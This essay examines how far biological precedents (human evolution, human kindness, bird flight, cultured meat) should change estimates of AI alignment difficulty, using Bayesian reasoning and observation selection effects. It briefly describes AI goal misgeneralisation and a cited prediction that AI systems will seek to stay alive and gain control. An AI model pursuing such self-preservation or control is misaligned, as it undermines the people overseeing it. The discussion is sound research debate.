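# How much biological precedents should shift estimates of alignment difficulty

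## What a biological precedent is, and the two opposite lessons drawn from humans

A biological precedent is a case in which evolution, development or breeding has produced a capacity that engineers also want. Birds fly, some soil bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use, and brains reason. Each is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not how hard it is to make. Inventors and forecasters have long argued from such cases. In artificial intelligence (AI), people argue most about the human precedent, and they draw two opposite lessons from it. Some researchers take human evolution as a warning that a trained AI will end up with goals its makers didn't intend. Others take ordinary human kindness as proof that a learning process can produce minds that care about others.

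### Alignment, and the processes people compare with AI training

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, including in situations unlike its training. (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, use a looser wording, on which the systems should "behave in ways that humans prefer". "Pursue" is stricter, since a system can behave well for a while without having the right goal.)

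*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recounts a well-known example of missing the target. In a 2002 book, Hibbard proposed programming a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to maximise human happiness. A critic asked how the program would measure its success. If it counted smiles, the most efficient approach would be to fill the universe with smileys made from whatever material it could find.

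The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of mistake goal misspecification, meaning that the objective developers write down is an imperfect proxy for the one they have in mind. It separately lists goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but is wrong on new data. For example, a robot trained to tidy offices where everything on the floor is rubbish may learn to bin whatever is on the floor, earn a perfect score, and then bin the toys in a family home. The move from office to home is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations a system is trained in and those it later meets. The warning from human evolution is mostly about misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the developers' measure is exactly right.

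Four processes come up constantly in these arguments, two from biology and two from computing.

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. A drought shortens the growing season, so plants that flower early should leave more seed than late-flowering ones. The textbook chapter *Natural Selection* describes how Steve Franks and colleagues tested this on field mustard by comparing plants from before and after a drought. The post-drought plants flowered earlier because the mix of genes in the population had changed, not because any individual plant had learned to. Biologists call the quantity that selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through its effect on the reproduction of relatives. A woman who helps her sister raise children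 adds to her own inclusive fitness, because her nieces and nephews carry some of the same genes.

Within-lifetime learning is how experience changes one brain, as opposed to how genes change across generations. A baby born in Seoul who grows up in Lisbon will speak Portuguese, but with the same genes would have learned Korean if raised in Seoul.

Gradient descent is the method behind modern AI systems. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The method repeatedly adjusts every parameter to reduce a measured error. Take a language model that has to continue the words "The capital of France is". At the start its parameters are random, and it gives "Paris" almost no probability. The training program calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and then moves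 that parameter a little in the direction that helps:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is one parameter, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is a small step size. After billions of such steps the model answers correctly. Nobody has to understand how it does so. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares training a model to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about photosynthesis.

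Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely by rewarding it. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often. Developers train chatbots in a similar way. People judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Gradient descent usually makes these adjustments too, but the signal now comes from a reward instead of a correct next word.

### Five questions a precedent might answer

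Someone who points to a bird, a bacterium or a kind human being could be trying to settle any of these:

- Can it be done at all?
- At what cost, in money, energy, labour or computation?
- How soon will engineers manage it?
- How reliably will the result work, over many copies and in conditions that nobody foresaw?
- By which method, nature's own or some other?

People easily move between them because a firm yes to the first feels like progress on the rest. Beef is a good everyday example of how little may follow from that yes.

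A cow is an existence proof that animal cells can grow into beef on cheap plant matter. In 2013 the Dutch scientist Mark Post presented a burger that his team had grown from cow cells outside a cow. According to Scientific American's *Test-Tube Burger*, the five-ounce patty consisted of 20,000 strips of cultured tissue, took about three months to produce and cost $325,000, or roughly $2.3 million per kilogram. Beef in the European Union cost €7.60 per kilogram in February 2026, so the first engineered version was more than 100,000 times as expensive as the natural one. The comparison is a bit unfair to Post, since much of the money went on working out how to do it for the first time, but nobody could have worked out that cost by studying cows.

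It would not have produced a date either. Smithsonian Magazine's *Test Tube Burgers Get a $324,989 Price Cut* reported that Post later expected to get the price down to about $11 a burger "soon". Six years after the first burger, Mosa Meat, the company Post co-founded, projected a price of about €9 once it had scaled up production, according to Firstpost. In December 2025 the company raised another €15 million to bring the price down, though its chief executive said in a press statement that its burgers had reached a price fit for restaurant menus, according to Biofuels Digest's *Burgernomics* (2025). In July 2026, thirteen years after the first burger, the price still had not fallen to the roughly €10 per kilogram at which the consultancy Arthur D Little thought cultivated meat would really compete with ordinary meat. The consultancy called that price "scheduled" in FoodNavigator's *Will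 cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026).

Reliability and method were also separate problems. Unlike a cow, a steel tank of warm nutrient broth has no immune system. The consultancy Arthur D Little warns that vessels above 10,000 litres often concentrate the risk of contamination instead of saving money, although the Australian company Vow has built one of 22,000 litres. The production method has little in common with a cow's. Blood feeds the muscle in a living animal, while producers bathe loose cells in a growth medium, which remains their largest expense. Arthur D Little expects producers to expand by copying a proven production line from site to site.

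Even as evidence that cultured beef was possible, the cow proved less than it seemed to. It showed that beef grows inside cows, but not that cells would form something edible in a dish, which Post's burger later demonstrated. The cow was still some evidence about cost, because it showed that no law of physics makes beef expensive by every route. It didn't show whether or when people would find a cheap route of their own.

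### The two arguments from humans

The pessimistic argument is that humans do not aim at what natural selection favoured. Selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness, but it produced creatures that want food, sex, company and children, and hardly any of them aim at fitness itself. Satisfying those desires used to go along with leaving descendants, but when contraception let people have sex without having children, they gladly used it. Similarly, ancestors who enjoyed sugar found energy-rich food and survived, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but, as AI Frontiers points out, has no nutritional value. By analogy, developers who train an AI on some measure of helpfulness should expect it to acquire drives that merely coincided with helpfulness during training and that diverge from it once the AI has new options. Alignment would then be hard, because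 rewarding an AI for the right behaviour does not give it the right goal.

This view is held mainly by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism, puts the point in its strongest form. It argues that training hard on an exact and simple target still does not give the trained mind that target as its goal, and that this happened "in the only case we know about", human evolution. Soares argues on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but after technology advanced, the same taste led them to eat snacks like Oreos and Doritos.

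How convincing the argument is depends on how strong a conclusion it is meant to support. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay that criticizes the argument, accepts that a process which selects for some criterion *can* produce a creature with other goals, but rejects the inference that AI training *will* do so. Much of the later dispute is about how far the first claim supports the second.

The optimistic argument begins with upbringing. Most children grow into adults who care about at least some other people for those people's own sake, and a fair number extend this concern to strangers and animals. Genes provide a learning process and some built-in sources of reward and discomfort. The concern then develops through a couple of decades of experience, usually guided by people with no expert training, and nobody has to program it in directly. So at least one physical learning process,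 with limited experience, already does something close to what alignment researchers want. They can study how it works and try to reproduce the parts that matter. On this view, alignment looks tractable, or at least much less mysterious than pessimists suppose.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner are the researchers most closely associated with this line of thought. Pope is also a leading critic of the pessimistic argument and attacks it directly in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities carry over to new domains far from its training but its alignment does not. A review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, lists Beren Millidge, Kaj Sotala and Jacob Cannell among the others who have written about it. Some people counted as optimists have only rejected the pessimistic argument, which doesn't require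 accepting the optimistic one.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a variant at a conference in August 2025. He called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, and urged developers to give AI something like maternal instincts (Fortune, 2025), though he also predicted in the same talk that smart AI systems would soon seek to stay alive and gain more control. His example differs from Pope and Turner's because they stress what a brain learns, whereas instincts depend a good deal on genes.

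### Two facts about one species

A couple who use contraception and adopt a child do poorly by the standard of genetic fitness, and they care deeply about someone unrelated to them. These two facts are compatible, and each side of the debate can cite one of them as an example.

Pessimists point out that selection for fitness over many generations did not produce adults who aim at fitness. Optimists point out that growing up among other people tends to produce adults who care about some of them. The first fact links genes to desires, and the second links experience to desires. Both sides also have to choose a stand-in for what an AI's makers intend, because evolution intended nothing. Pessimists choose genetic fitness and count humans as a failure, while optimists choose the welfare of other people and count humans as a fair success.

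So both facts can be true, and neither cancels the other. If natural selection is a poor model of gradient descent, the pessimists lose an argument, but the optimists still have to show that childhood is a better model. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves concede part of the first point in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that natural selection adjusts a small genome while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the AI directly, and they advise using biological analogies with care. How far either fact should move a probability depends on how closely the natural process matches AI training in the respects that matter, and one process may match better than the other.

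The two arguments also bear on different items in the list of five. Contraception is evidence about whether training towards a target reliably produces a mind with that target. Human kindness bears most directly on whether alignment is possible at all, which Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, does not dispute. "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle," he writes in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, and he guesses that people who had a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doubts that people will find the methods in time and get them right on the first attempt that matters. Pointing out that kind people exist does very little to answer that doubt. The optimist has to defend the larger claim that engineers could borrow the way people come to care about one another, and that it works often enough to rely on.

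## How far an existing natural solution should move a probability

People cite kind adults or contraception to change others' estimates of how hard AI alignment is. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, given how probable the precedent would be if the disputed claim were true and how probable if it were false. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so most of the numbers below are invented. The exercise is still useful because some popular arguments from biology are weak on almost any plausible numbers.

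### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis, $\neg H$ is its negation, $E$ is the observation and the upright bar means "given". The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

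In the medical test example from Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, one patient in five has a disease, which makes the odds 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. A patient with a positive result therefore has odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of being sick. A test that came back positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would shift the odds by the same amount, because only the ratio of the two probabilities enters the calculation (Mortera and Dawid 2008, *Probability and evidence*).

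Kind adults are what one would expect if alignment were tractable, but their value as evidence also depends on how surprising they would be if alignment were very hard. People who argue from precedents often forget this. Yudkowsky grants that alignment is possible in principle, so he has little reason to find kind adults surprising.

Timing is also a problem, because people already know that birds fly and that parents love their children before they start estimating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* points out that updating on a fact changes nothing if the fact is already part of someone's background knowledge. One can instead let the precedent help set the starting estimate, or imagine an estimate made without the precedent and apply the ratio to that. Starting from a 50% already influenced by a lifetime among kind people, and then multiplying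 by a ratio for kind people, counts the same evidence twice.

### Allowing for doubt about relevance

So far the calculation assumes that the precedent bears on the engineering problem at all. Let $r$ be its relevance, meaning the probability that the precedent and the engineering problem share the causes that matter. If they do share them, the observation has probability $a$ when the hypothesis is true and $b$ when it is false. If they don't, the truth of the hypothesis makes no difference, and the observation has some probability $c$ either way. Averaging over the two possibilities gives an effective likelihood ratio:

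$$\frac{ra + (1-r)c}{rb + (1-r)c}$$

Take an invented example with $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.5$, and an estimate that starts at 50%.

| Relevance $r$ | Effective ratio | A 50% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 1.06 | 51% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

A precedent that would be fairly strong evidence if it were certainly relevant shifts a probability by six points if the chance that it's relevant is one in five. But someone who started at 10% would move only to about 12%.

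The ratio also depends on $c$. With $r$ still at 0.2, suppose an irrelevant precedent would rarely have come out this way, so that $c$ is 0.05. The ratio rises to 2.2, because the observation is now hard to explain unless the precedent is relevant. If $c$ is 1, the ratio drops to 1.14. An advocate who searches all of biology for a favourable case will nearly always find one, which pushes $c$ towards 1 and probably raises $b$ too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar complaint about analogies in general: their advocates pick out the similarities and their critics pick out the differences, so the known points of comparison are never a random sample.

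In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann derived a formula of the same form for a scientist whose instrument may be broken. The instrument either reports the truth or gives random readings. In one example, the hypothesis starts at 50%, the instrument has a 50% chance of working, and a working instrument would give a positive reading 75% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 25% of the time if it is false. A positive reading raises the probability of the hypothesis to 62.5%, whereas the same reading from an instrument known to work would raise it to 75%.

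Their basic model assumes that whether the instrument works is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. That assumption is less plausible for precedents. If AI training resembles a human childhood, the resemblance might itself make alignment easier, and then $r$ and the hypothesis are not independent. The formula is best taken as a rough guide to how quickly a precedent loses evidential weight as doubt about its relevance grows.

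John Stuart Mill's method would set $r$ by counting shared properties. If two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, he thought, the probability that they will agree in the next is 0.9. This fails because there is no natural way to count properties and because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an irrelevant similarity from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", for swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" for line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

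Later philosophers judged analogies by their causes. Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally linked, in the familiar case, to the feature being inferred. Paul Bartha requires the arguer to state that link explicitly and check that nothing known about the new case breaks it. Brains and artificial networks both contain many simple connected units and learn from experience, but these similarities give little reason to expect kindness in an AI unless they are what make people kind. If kindness depends mostly on rewards that evolution built into the brain, an AI could learn the way people do without having those rewards.

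### Why the brain's complexity is weak evidence

Sometimes the likelihood ratio is close to 1 even when the precedent is obviously relevant. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo discusses a common argument that powerful AI must be far off because the human brain is intricate, poorly understood and extremely efficient, and AI systems lack many of its features. He replies that evolution would have made the brain look like that in any case. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough, he writes, "my brain would still look the way it does."

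He gives five reasons:

- Evolved things usually puzzle people even when an easy design would do the job. Before the Wright brothers, people watched buzzards soar without flapping and few realised that air also moves up and down.
- A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth harder, so evolution had good reason to find clever ways of saving space.
- Ten times the training would mean a much longer childhood, with more chances to be eaten. It is safer to build in some behaviour as instinct.
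- Evolution was already trying out millions of individuals over millions of generations, so searching for refinements cost it almost nothing extra.
- A brain with no instincts might be very capable and still leave few descendants, because nothing would direct its abilities towards reproduction.

An engineer with a big budget for hardware and electricity faces almost none of these pressures. So evolution was about as likely to produce a complex brain whether or not a simple, larger design would also work. Kokotajlo accepts that an argument from the brain could still succeed if a critic named a particular property, showed that powerful AI needs it, and showed that engineers won't get it soon after they have enough size and training time. He sketches one such argument, based on how much less data people need than AI systems do, and calls it good, though he isn't persuaded. He also admits that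 his favourite precedent, powered flight, is only weak evidence for his side, even with the engine data he collected.

In the fifth reason, Kokotajlo suggests that most of the brain's complexity may serve to keep people pursuing reproduction and have little to do with making them intelligent. If so, the complexity is still poor evidence that intelligence is hard to build. It could be better evidence that steering an intelligent system takes a lot of machinery, though that would also depend on whether evolution had a simpler alternative.

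### Why intelligent observers always find that intelligence evolved

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to do so before long. One step in this argument is that if evolution produced intelligence, doing so can't have been very hard for evolution. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines that step.

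"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two hypotheses. On Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. On Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one living planet in $10^{1000}$ produces intelligent life. The existence of people on Earth does not count against the second hypothesis, because planets where intelligence failed to evolve have no one to observe the failure. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved there, so the observation has probability 1 on either hypothesis and the likelihood ratio is 1.

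People disagree about whether that is the right way to reason, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You wake up, see that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the actual observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Once you see that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everybody would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails.

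Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. So you start by considering tails 100 times as likely as heads, since it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then brings you back to even odds.

For evolution, SSA and SIA give very different answers. Under SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that people evolved is no evidence about how hard it was. Under SIA, someone who would otherwise rate the two hypotheses equally should consider Non-hard Intelligence $10^{1000}$ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it gives the universe that many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom remark that even if all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that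 Hard Intelligence is false.

Many readers will see that bet as a reason to distrust SIA. Another strange result is that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must, under SIA, become certain of it. Those who accept SIA anyway can stop here, with a strong argument that intelligence is not very hard to evolve. Everyone else needs evidence from the details of Earth's history.

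### Octopuses, crows and locks

The selection effect covers only what had to happen for observers to exist, which excludes echolocation. If echolocation arises on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, then under SSA, finding it on Earth should make us favour 100% by 100 to 1. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) likewise holds that we can argue a step was probable only if it occurred off our own line of ancestors, and suggests looking at what octopuses developed after their line split from ours.

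The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, rival the great apes on some measures of intelligence. Biologists call it convergent evolution when a trait evolves separately in different lineages. These cases count against the idea that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal took extraordinary luck.

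Someone who believes that human-level intelligence is hard can still account for the intelligence of crows and octopuses in two ways, as Shulman noted in slides on the subject. First, the difficult step may come later, between a crow and a person. Chess programs beat people at chess without being on the way to general intelligence, and octopus brains might be a similar dead end. The absence of a second human-level species is only weak evidence for this view, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from arising. Second, the unlikely step may have come earlier. Nervous systems evolved only once, and some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor may have made all later brains possible. Eyes likewise evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

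Timing provides a clue about the later period. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and you hear only about those who succeed. The easiest lock takes about half a minute on average and the hardest 100 hours. Among the successes, though, the hard locks all seem to take about the same time, because anyone who got stuck on one ran out of time. Even a lock that would normally take a million years will seem to have taken 0.2 or 0.3 hours. The time left over at the end is typically about as long as one hard lock took, so a large leftover suggests that there weren't many hard locks.

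Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left. Hanson calculated that if evolution had to get through seven hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. With dozens of hard steps, the percentage would be far lower. Humans and chimpanzees separated only six million years ago, so under this model it is very unlikely that more than one hard step has happened since. The model can't show that this one step, if there was one, was only moderately hard. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), a reassessment of the model by Mills and colleagues led to an alternative, based on the geological and biological record, that implies no hard steps.

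Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't destroy it. SIA supports the argument strongly, and SSA perhaps moderately. They add that getting from "not very hard for evolution" to "not very hard for engineers" requires some optimism about engineers, which evidence from evolution can't justify. This step depends on $r$ in the formula above.

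### Does the same effect apply to cooperation?

The following argument about kindness is a speculative extension of Shulman and Bostrom's argument about intelligence.

A species whose members never cooperated could not debate alignment, because such a debate needs language, schools, laboratories and people who mostly keep their promises. Any species that debates the subject will therefore find a good deal of cooperation among its own members, however rarely evolution produces cooperative minds. Under SSA, with the participants in such debates as the reference class, the mere fact that humans cooperate would then provide almost no evidence of how readily evolution produces cooperation. Under SIA, it would again be strong evidence that evolution produces cooperation easily, for the same reasons and with the same drawbacks as before.

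The selection effect guarantees only as much cooperation as a species needs to have this debate, and fear of punishment or concern for reputation might supply enough. People also look after strangers, animals and the dying, who can do little for them in return. To the extent that a technological species could have managed without that kind of concern, the selection effect does not explain why people have it. It also does not explain differences within our species. Given that humans have whatever genes make kindness possible, how often different upbringings produce caring adults is ordinary evidence, at least within the range that keeps a civilisation going.

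Other species can provide evidence about empathy, as they did about intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that credits elephants with empathy, tool use and a sense of number, and people could be debating AI even if elephants had no empathy. But elephants and humans are both mammals, whose mothers nurse their young, so empathy in the two species may have a common origin.

The pessimists' example seems less affected by selection. It isn't obvious that a species has to invent contraception, or stop caring about its genetic fitness, before it can argue about AI. Perhaps it does have to contain people who would rather do mathematics than raise as many children as possible, in which case a selection effect applies to the pessimists' example too.

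### Two checks on any precedent

If an observation moves an estimate, the opposite observation must move it the other way, so it is useful to check whether it would have. In the invented example with full relevance, the precedent's absence would have had a ratio of 0.1 to 0.7 and cut the estimate from 50% to 12.5%. At a relevance of 0.2, the absence would have cut the estimate only to 44%.

If humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness single-mindedly, a pessimist might have taken this as proof that training produces ruthless maximisers. That pessimist can't also count people's use of contraception as evidence that alignment is hard. The same test applies to optimists. If most children grew up callous, Pope and Turner might have concluded that alignment is harder, or that childhood is too unlike AI training to matter. Anyone who would have drawn the second conclusion should also give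 little weight to children growing up kind.

Passing this check doesn't make a precedent strong, because an observation that everybody expected moves an estimate very little. In Kokotajlo's case, suppose, with invented numbers again, that the brain had a 95% chance of turning out to be complex if a simple, larger design would work, and a 99% chance if it wouldn't. If we started with a 50% estimate that the simple design works, finding a complex brain would lower it to 49%, while finding a simple one would have raised it to 83%.

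The other check is whether several precedents are one case counted more than once. Five independent precedents with a ratio of 1.26 each have a combined ratio of about 3.2, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 76%. If all five describe a single case, the ratio is still 1.26 and the probability should rise only to 56%. For example, a mother's love, a lasting friendship, an adoption and a gift to a stranger should count as one case of minds learning to care, because they all come from one species with one evolutionary history. If human learning turns out to be irrelevant to AI training, all four are irrelevant.

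Bovens and Hartmann showed that a second positive reading of the same quantity from the same doubtful instrument adds some support, because a broken instrument that gives random readings is less likely to repeat a result. In some conditions, it adds more support than a reading from a second instrument. But Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that independent sources are again preferable if unreliable sources are biased instead of random. Bias is the better model for a list of kind acts, since someone who collects examples from a species in which kindness is common will keep finding them, whatever is true of AI.

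The pessimists' examples shouldn't be counted as independent evidence either. Contraception, sucralose and Oreos all show how one species, shaped by one process, behaved after its surroundings changed quickly. Dogs are closer to a separate case, because breeders deliberately selected them for particular traits.

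## Powered flight: what birds did and did not predict

People who argue from nature to engineering cite flight more than any other case, and it is unusually well documented. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made a powered flight of 120 feet, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's edition of Orville Wright's *How We Made The First Flight*. Long before that, several people had written down what they expected of flying machines and why. Their forecasts show how much anyone could learn from birds without hindsight.

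### Lift, power and control

A flying machine needs lift to hold it up, power to keep it moving, and control to balance and steer it. Birds manage all of this with one pair of wings, and early designers assumed that a machine had to flap its wings for both lift and forward motion. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits the English baronet George Cayley with realizing that a fixed wing could supply the lift while something else pushed the machine forward.

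In 1809 Cayley, in *On Aerial Navigation*, worked out the forces on a wing tilted slightly upwards. The air pushes at right angles to the surface, so most of the push holds the machine up and a small part drags it back:

$$D = W\tan\alpha$$

Here $W$ is the weight, $\alpha$ is the angle of the wing and $D$ is the drag the engine must overcome. A man and machine weighing 200 pounds together, with the wing at six degrees, meet about 21 pounds of drag. Overcoming this drag at Cayley's speed of 35 feet per second takes roughly 1.3 horsepower, not counting the resistance of the pilot's body and the frame.

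An engine also has to lift its own weight, so the relevant measure is its power-to-weight ratio. Cayley wrote that flight needed only an engine with more power for its weight "than the animal system of muscles", and he expected families to be travelling by air "soon". He was encouraged by reports that a watchmaker in Vienna had risen into the air on artificial wings, but the reports did not mention that a balloon was carrying most of the man's weight.

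Powered flight took another 94 years. Cayley's design for a light steam engine comes to about 163 pounds per horsepower, which seemed good to him because the engine would do the work of six men and weigh little more than one man. In the conclusion to *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), the American engineer Octave Chanute estimated that a bird has about 20 pounds of muscle per horsepower in ordinary flight, and 5 or 6 pounds during the brief effort of taking off. Cayley had identified the right variable, weight per unit of power, but his engine was about eight times too heavy by the standard of ordinary bird flight. He also believed he had already dealt with control, reporting "perfect steadiness, safety, and steerage" in his gliders.

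Control was very hard. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a speech to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright (1901) demonstrated the problem by dropping a sheet of paper, which turned over and darted about instead of settling. Every shift in the wind moves the point on a wing where the lift acts, and the pilot has to keep bringing it back into line with the centre of gravity. People who watched birds had little idea of this, because a bird balances so well that, in Wright's words, "its skill is not apparent to our sight". Human kindness may mislead us in the same way. It comes easily to most people, but we can't tell from that how much has to go right in a brain to produce it.

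### What engineers took from birds and what they dropped

Aircraft designers took the idea of curved wings from birds. Cayley weighed and measured many birds and found that a rook carries about a pound per square foot of wing. Experiments with flat plates could not explain that much lift, and he suspected that the wing's curve did. *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* (Harvey, de Croon and colleagues, Journal of Experimental Biology, 2023) reports that Horatio Phillips patented a curved wing section inspired by birds in 1884. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal, who also studied birds closely, built the first successful hang glider and made about 2,000 glides before a fall killed him in 1896.

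Designers didn't always study birds carefully. They built thin wings because they thought birds had them. The outer part of a bird's wing is thin because it consists of feathers, but the inner part contains bone and muscle and is much thicker. Engineers later discovered that a thicker wing with a rounder front edge can tilt further before it stalls. Harvey and colleagues think a closer look at birds might have produced better wings sooner. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* instead attributes the thin wings to following birds too closely, and suggests that thin wings delayed the development of wings strong enough to need no external struts or wires. If Harvey and colleagues' review describes the anatomy correctly, the designers copied birds inaccurately rather than too closely.

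Aircraft designers had to abandon flapping. Muscles pull, but engines turn a shaft, and converting that rotation into anything like a wingbeat takes heavy gearing. Jim Usherwood of the Royal Veterinary College adds in *Want to fly?* (2008) that a flapping wing has to stop and start on every stroke, which takes power, while a propeller keeps turning. Lilienthal tried to fit an engine to a flapping machine, without success. Nobody flew straight and level in a pilot-powered flapping aircraft until more than a century after the Wrights' flight, and that aircraft had a 32-metre wingspan. Designers also used cloth instead of feathers, although Chanute wondered whether the texture of a feather might be worth imitating.

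Some similarities between birds and aircraft are coincidental. The upturned wing tips of many airliners resemble the spread feathers of a soaring eagle, but engineers derived them almost entirely from aerodynamic theory.

### The dispute over the Wrights and the buzzards

The Wrights kept their machine level from side to side by twisting its wings, so that one end met the air at a steeper angle and rose. Callander's *The Critical Twist* (1989) quotes a letter from the spring of 1900 in which Wilbur told Chanute that buzzards tipped by a gust recover "by a torsion of the tips of the wings". Years later Orville said he could think of nothing original that the brothers had learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning "the secret of magic from a magician", where you notice the important movements only after you know the trick. A visitor recalled in *The Spectator* (1948) that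 Orville, discussing how buzzards stay up without flapping, said the brothers had watched them for months and learnt nothing until they could fly themselves. Orville did credit a book on ornithology with reviving their interest in flight, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*.

By 1909 the brothers were suing a rival builder, Glenn Curtiss, over their control system, so the origin of the idea had become a legal matter. Chanute, by then on bad terms with them, said the idea of twisting wings was ancient and pointed to a patent of 1897. Wilbur's letter deserves more weight than Orville's later account because Wilbur wrote it before there was anything to sue over.

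Even so, the letter only shows that buzzards suggested what to aim for. According to Callander, Wilbur thought of a way to build it when he idly twisted the cardboard box from a bicycle inner tube while talking to a customer. The gliders still slid sideways until the brothers added a movable rudder, which no bird has, and they didn't let the pilot work the rudder and wings separately until 1905. Wilbur said he left off the tail in 1900 because tails seemed to cause more trouble than they cured. The University of Houston's *The Airplane as a Bird* instead says early aeroplanes lacked vertical tails because birds do, which may be true of some designers.

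### Engine power and bird muscle

Kokotajlo, who uses flight as a precedent for AI, suspected that aeroplanes arrived soon after engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He checked the Wrights' engine and found it close, then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. Their graph shows engines improving over the decades and matching bird muscle at about the time of the first flight. On this evidence, an observer in the late 1800s who ignored every mystery about birds and tracked only engines would have made a good forecast of when powered flight would arrive.

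Kokotajlo lists gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of an entire locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine was about half of it. The figure for bird muscle comes from a single species, but he thinks the graph would look much the same even if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful. He considers flight alone weak evidence about AI and would like someone to examine other inventions with an obvious biological counterpart. If flight proved typical, he would count that as strong evidence that powerful AI would come soon.

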